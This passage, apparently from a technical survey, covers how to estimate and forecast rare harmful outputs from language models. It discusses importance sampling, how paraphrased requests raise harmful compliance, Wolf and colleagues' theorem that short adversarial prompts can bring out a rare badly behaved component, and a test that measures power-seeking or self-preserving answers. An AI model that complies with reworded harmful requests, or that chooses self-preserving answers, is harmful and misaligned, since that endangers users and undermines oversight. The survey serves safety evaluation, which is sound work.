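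Pernice and Aranguri present this as a saving in estimating how often the model complies, but they tested only how well the method ranked requests. The ranking would have been the same if every estimate had been 100 times too low. Their judge also checked only whether an answer was a refusal, not how harmful it was.

The method's main requirement is a less safe version of the same model, which developers can easily provide. After positive-only fine-tuning, for example, they could use the model from before the training.

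### How a confident estimate can be wrong

The most serious error in all these methods is under-coverage, which means sampling some kinds of harmful completion far too rarely. Suppose a model produces one kind of harmful answer with a total probability of one in 100 million, and a second kind with a total probability of one in a million. A proposal model produces the first kind half the time but the second only once in 10 million samples. In a run of 10,000 samples, the second kind has a 99.9% chance of never appearing. The estimate is then about one in 100 million, 100 times too low.

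A tester could not detect the error from the samples. If the weights on the first kind are nearly equal, the effective sample size is about 5,000 and the estimated error is about 1%. In the one run in 1,000 that includes the second kind, the estimate is about 0.1%, around 1,000 times too high. A tester who does only one run will almost certainly get the low figure.

Yang and colleagues use effective sample size to tune their penalty, but warn that this measure can't confirm that the proposal covers every way the event can happen. The penalty also can't fix a poor surrogate. If the surrogate leaves out one kind of harmful answer, that kind may never turn up in training.

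Agreement between two methods is reassuring only if they are likely to miss different outputs. For example, a proposal model trained to agree to requests and an abliterated model could both assign too little probability to answers that refuse first and then provide the harmful content.

### Why the best-checked events are single tokens

The most direct way to detect under-coverage is to compare the estimate with a trustworthy reference value. Plain sampling provides one for moderately rare events, but it quickly becomes too noisy as events get rarer. Liu and colleagues' reference value for toxic stories came from 13 toxic outputs in about a million, so its relative error is about 28%, which is too large to show which estimator's average was closest to the true probability. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 100 billion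 completions.

Token events have a shortcut. At every position, the model calculates the probability that the chosen token comes next, even if it then picks another. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every completion:

$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t p(v \mid y_{i,<t})\,\mathbf{1}[v \text{ has not yet appeared}]$$

Here $v$ is the chosen token and $y_{i,<t}$ is the text of completion $i$ before position $t$. If the token has a probability of $10^{-10}$ at each of ten positions, the completion contributes $10^{-9}$ even if the token never appears in it. With about a million ordinary completions, Yang and colleagues measured the rarest tokens to within about 1%. The methods they were testing could not use these probabilities and were given only whether the token had appeared.

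Measuring harm has no similar shortcut, because the model never calculates the probability that a judge will flag the finished answer. The judge's false alarms would also have to be much rarer than the harm being measured.

Some accuracy measures can also hide under-coverage. A common one averages the squared relative error, which is 81 for an estimate ten times too high but only 1 for an estimate of zero. On a one-in-a-million event, plain sampling with 1,000 completions would score about 1,000, so a method that always returned zero would appear about a thousand times better. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the token with the worst estimates, most of them too low, appeared to show the largest improvement over plain sampling. The researchers therefore measure how many factors of ten separate each estimate from the truth, and treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

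The table gives the rarest event for which researchers compared each method with a separate reference value.

| Method | Rarest event checked | Access needed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Unalignment | One in a billion for a single token; 6 in 100,000 for profanity | Weights, for training a copy | The surrogate or the trained copy neglects some ways the event can happen |
| Dorman and colleagues' method | One in 100,000 for a single token; found nothing for rarer ones | Ability to continue partial answers, and a score | The edits never reach the event |
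| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | One in 80,000 for toxic stories, with large errors | Control over partial answers, and examples for learning the twist | Most copies descend from a few openings |
| Weighted ensemble | One in 80,000 for toxic stories | Control over partial answers and a score; internal states for the best results | Poor grouping makes it less precise than plain sampling |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | One in 100,000 for complying with a request, checked only by ranking | Logits of the model and of a less safe version | The trend bends beyond the measured range |

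## What does a small harmful mass mean across many queries and differently worded prompts?

If every query had a harmful mass of one in a million, a service would still give about 1,000 harmful answers per billion queries. But harmful mass varies enormously between queries, and even between wordings of the same request, so a few dangerous queries can account for most of the harm. Developers can use a much smaller test set to forecast how dangerous the worst queries will be, but the forecast can be badly wrong when users ask kinds of questions that the test set lacks.

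### From one answer to a billion

If every query has harmful mass $m$ and a service answers $n$ queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-(1-m)^n$$

and the expected number of harmful answers is $nm$. With $m$ at one in a million and $n$ at a million, the expected number is 1 and the chance of at least one is 63%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures and approximate the chance by $nm$, which would make it 100%, but that approximation only works when $nm$ is far below 1.

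| Harmful mass | 100,000 queries | 1 million queries | 1 billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in a trillion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by query volume in this way. It reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in expected failures. It estimates each model's failure rate from 9,000 answers to 90 prompts. If a model gave no harmful answers in such a test, its average harmful mass on those prompts could still be as high as 0.033%, or about 330,000 harmful answers per billion queries.

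When harmful mass varies between queries, the formula still works if $m$ is the average over the service's traffic and each query is an independent draw from that traffic. This average can be very different from the harmful mass of a typical query. Suppose a service receives a million queries, where one has a harmful mass of 50% and each of the others has a harmful mass of one in a billion. The chance of at least one harmful answer is about 50%, but a developer who tested a typical query and applied the formula would predict 0.1%.

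### The same request in different words

Angell and colleagues measured how much a request's wording affects its harmful mass. They asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, for 25 paraphrases of each StrongREJECT request, without asking it to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four of the 313 requests, which left 309. The researchers then estimated the harmful mass of every version by importance sampling. The table gives their results for two requests, including the highest estimate among each request's 25 paraphrases.

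| Model | First request: original / worst paraphrase | Second request: original / worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ / 0.15% | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ / 0.14% | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ / 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 / 14% | 0.02% / 45% |

For Phi-4, paraphrasing the first request raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, a factor of 300 million. The true factor may be much smaller. An estimate as low as 5 in a trillion can easily miss more likely kinds of harmful answer, as explained earlier, and 1.5 in a thousand is the highest of 25 noisy estimates, which tends to be too high.

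The researchers also ran a check by plain sampling, which avoids both problems. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 new answers to the original wording and 100 to its worst paraphrase. Switching from the original to the paraphrase raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

This comparison doesn't show that paraphrasing raises harmful mass on average. Even if the original were no different from the 25 paraphrases, the worst paraphrase would have more harmful mass than the original 25 times out of 26. Some paraphrases also changed the request slightly. One printed example leaves out the user's admission that the plan is to trick a shop, which makes the request sound more innocent.

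The results show that we can learn little about other wordings by testing one. Suppose a million people send Phi-4 the first request, and one in 1,000 of them uses the worst paraphrase. If everyone else's wording is as safe as the original appears to be, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 78%, almost all of it from those 1,000 people. If everyone used the original wording, the chance would be one in 200,000.

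### Can some prompt always trigger the harm?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that rare bad behaviour always leaves a model open to attack. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is a badly behaved component with a small weight $\alpha$, and $P_+$ is a well-behaved one. A prompt $s$ changes the weights according to how likely each component would be to produce it:

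$$\frac{\text{new weight of } P_-}{\text{new weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

An attacker can therefore write text that the bad component is much more likely to produce. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely under the bad component.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
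| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 18 | 98.5% |

The two components reach even odds after about 14 sentences, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8.

The theorem uses a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It assumes that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that each new sentence written by the bad component favours that component by a factor of more than $e^\beta$ in the typical case. Then for any small $\epsilon$, some prompt of

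$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. With $\beta = 1$, $\alpha$ at one in a million and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about 20 sentences.

Making the bad component rarer is a poor way to make harm impossible, because the length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only logarithmically with that rarity. With $\beta = 1$, making the component ten times rarer adds only 2.3 sentences to the prompt. In the two-outcome model, each tenfold reduction in harmful mass takes about ten times as much positive-only training as the one before.

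Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common safeguards. A fixed safety prompt at the start of the conversation increases the length of text an attacker needs by an amount roughly proportional to the safety prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies shift it back toward the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total. Sampling $N$ answers and showing only the best adds $(\ln N)/\beta$ sentences to what the attacker must write, or about 7 sentences for 1,000 answers when $\beta = 1$.

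The theorem requires a component of the model that stays harmful from one sentence to the next. Softmax guarantees that harmful text has a nonzero probability, but it doesn't guarantee such a component. For example, if every sentence had a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful regardless of what came before it, no prompt could make harm more likely, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Real models are probably closer to the theorem's assumptions than this example is, since Qi and colleagues found that chat models often continue a harmful opening.

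Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody can extract the bad component described in the theorem, so as a stand-in they fine-tuned a copy of the model to show the negative side of a trait such as agreeableness, then used text from the copy as the prompt. The chat model's behaviour turned negative after a few sentences, close to the three they calculated from their measurements. A standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment shows that such prompts can be short, but it relied on a stand-in and measured attitudes in the next sentence rather than dangerous instructions.

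They also found that the estimated $\beta$ was about five times as large for the chat model as for the version without safety training. They conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. If training cut $\alpha$ from 1% to one in a million but raised $\beta$ from 1 to 5, the number of sentences needed for even odds would fall from 4.6 to 2.8.

The theorem proves that such a prompt exists, but not that anyone will write it. A very small $\beta$ could also make the prompt too long for the model's context window. To estimate how much harm a service will cause, a developer needs to know what users are likely to ask.

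### Forecasting the worst queries from a test set

Jones and colleagues forecast the harm from many queries by testing far fewer. They measure each test query's elicitation probability $p$ (its harmful mass, if the behaviour is giving a harmful answer) and transform it into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for the highest scores $\ln S(\psi)$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to rarer queries.

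Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so the line predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
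|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | $10^{-8}$ |
| 1,000 (measured) | $10^{-4}$ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 32% |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly find no harmful answers here, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include a query that the model answers harmfully one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts, then compared them with results from much larger sets. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in factors of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too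 high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the others must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. The method did better with larger test sets. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Low forecasts give false reassurance, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

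Most of these tests did not measure harmful mass directly, because sampling enough answers to every query would have cost too much. The researchers used three proxies:

- The probability of one particular harmful sentence. The model can calculate this in a single pass, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.
- The probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This skips the model's decision to comply, so it can be far higher than the harmful mass.
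- The share of sampled answers that contain the key word. This comes closest to harmful mass, but a refusal that mentions the word would also count.

The third proxy required 100 to 500 answers per query, so it was used only in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The test covered only substances for which no query in a set of 100 had reached 50%, where a developer would most need a forecast.

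The method also worked when nobody was trying to cause harm. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and measured how often each led the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The method's average error in estimating the highest probability was 0.06 orders of magnitude, about half the error from using a bell curve. These probabilities were much larger than those for the chemical and biological requests, so small errors were easier to achieve.

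Angell and colleagues made a forecast from estimates of harmful mass itself. They randomly divided their 7,725 paraphrases into 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with a harmful mass of at most $\tau$, the chance that $n$ new queries include one above $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of the evaluation queries have a harmful mass above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 100 new queries include at least one such query. The forecasts closely matched the results on the deployment set.

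This was an easier test than the one by Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was just over twice the size of the evaluation set, and the formula doesn't extrapolate. If no evaluation query exceeds $\tau$, then $F(\tau) = 1$ and the forecast is zero, however many queries users send. Each request also had 25 paraphrases, so a random split would almost certainly put some versions of every request in both sets. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it can predict the effect of new requests.

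### When the rarity lies in the prompt

A forecast can miss a very rare prompt that nearly always leads to harm. Wu and Hilton studied this kind of rarity by estimating how often a model outputs a single chosen token on random prompts. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion prompts from each of eight artificial distributions, then gave every estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost never find the rarest tokens.

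Two of their methods apply importance sampling to prompts instead of answers, searching for prompts that raise the chosen token's logit and then reweighting them. One method changes the probability of each prompt token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a long random walk, so it can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

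Searching for a prompt that produces a given output can fail even when the probability of that output is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Searching for the right prompt would be hopeless, but treating the output as random would give an accurate probability.

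The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of a token without finding a prompt that produces it. The main version splits the model's internal state for each prompt into two parts and recombines the parts from different prompts. With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial states. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual for one prompt in 10,000. The sample would contain six or seven unusual examples of each part, but probably no prompt with both. Recombining them gives about 43 artificial states with both, or one in 100 million, which is the correct probability if the parts are independent.

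Importance sampling gave the best results in Wu and Hilton's tests, but their scoring helped it. Their error measure assigns a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 to one ten times too high, and infinity to an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, and a developer would not have those probabilities in practice.

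*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison without this adjustment. The prompt searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because the two parts of the internal state are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. The paper adds a multilevel method that moves through possible internal states in stages, each bringing the chosen token's logit closer to the top. Its estimates were less biased but varied more. It generally did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, while activation extrapolation did best when underestimates were penalized much more. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

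These methods are still far from measuring harm in a deployed chatbot. The tests used models with at most four layers, a single output token and prompts made of independently chosen tokens. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each prompt, and nobody knows the probability that a user will type a given sentence. Wu and Hilton suggest generating prompts with a separate model, whose probabilities would be known, but the estimate would depend on how closely its prompts resemble those of real users.

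### What breaks a forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast by Jones and colleagues on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that the model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

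Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three main causes. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues found the same tendency. If the true pattern curves away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The third cause is a rare kind of prompt that the test set doesn't contain, which makes the forecast too low.

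A test set can miss a rare kind of prompt that greatly increases the number of harmful answers. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind with a harmful mass of 50%, and all the others are extremely safe. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous kind, but a million real queries would include about 100 of them and produce about 50 harmful answers. If the test set contains only safe queries, extending the line fitted to it cannot reveal the danger.

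Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and penalise the model for errors in the forecast. They apply an update only where it would lower the risk, so that the model can't improve the forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the method cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, while training only to reduce risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error for one small model by a factor of 3.3 in the median case. The method needs a training set large enough to include the rare kinds of prompt, so it offers no clear protection against kinds that nobody has collected.

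A forecast that is accurate for today's users can fail when different people start using the service or the same people ask different things. Suppose 99.99% of queries each have a harmful mass of one in 100 million, and the remaining 0.01% each have one in 1,000. The service gives about 110 harmful answers per billion queries. If the riskier queries grow to 1% of the traffic, perhaps because someone has published a wording that works, the number rises to about 10,000 per billion, even though the model and the harmful mass of each query haven't changed.

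Jones and colleagues did not test changes of this kind. Their deployment sets came from the same source as their test sets and were at most 1,000 times as large. They warn that real attackers adapt their queries to the model's answers, so a user who is refused may keep rewording a query until the model complies. They suggest updating the forecast during deployment with the queries that users send. This could reveal a gradual change early enough to respond, but a sudden change could cause harm before enough new queries arrived to alter the forecast.
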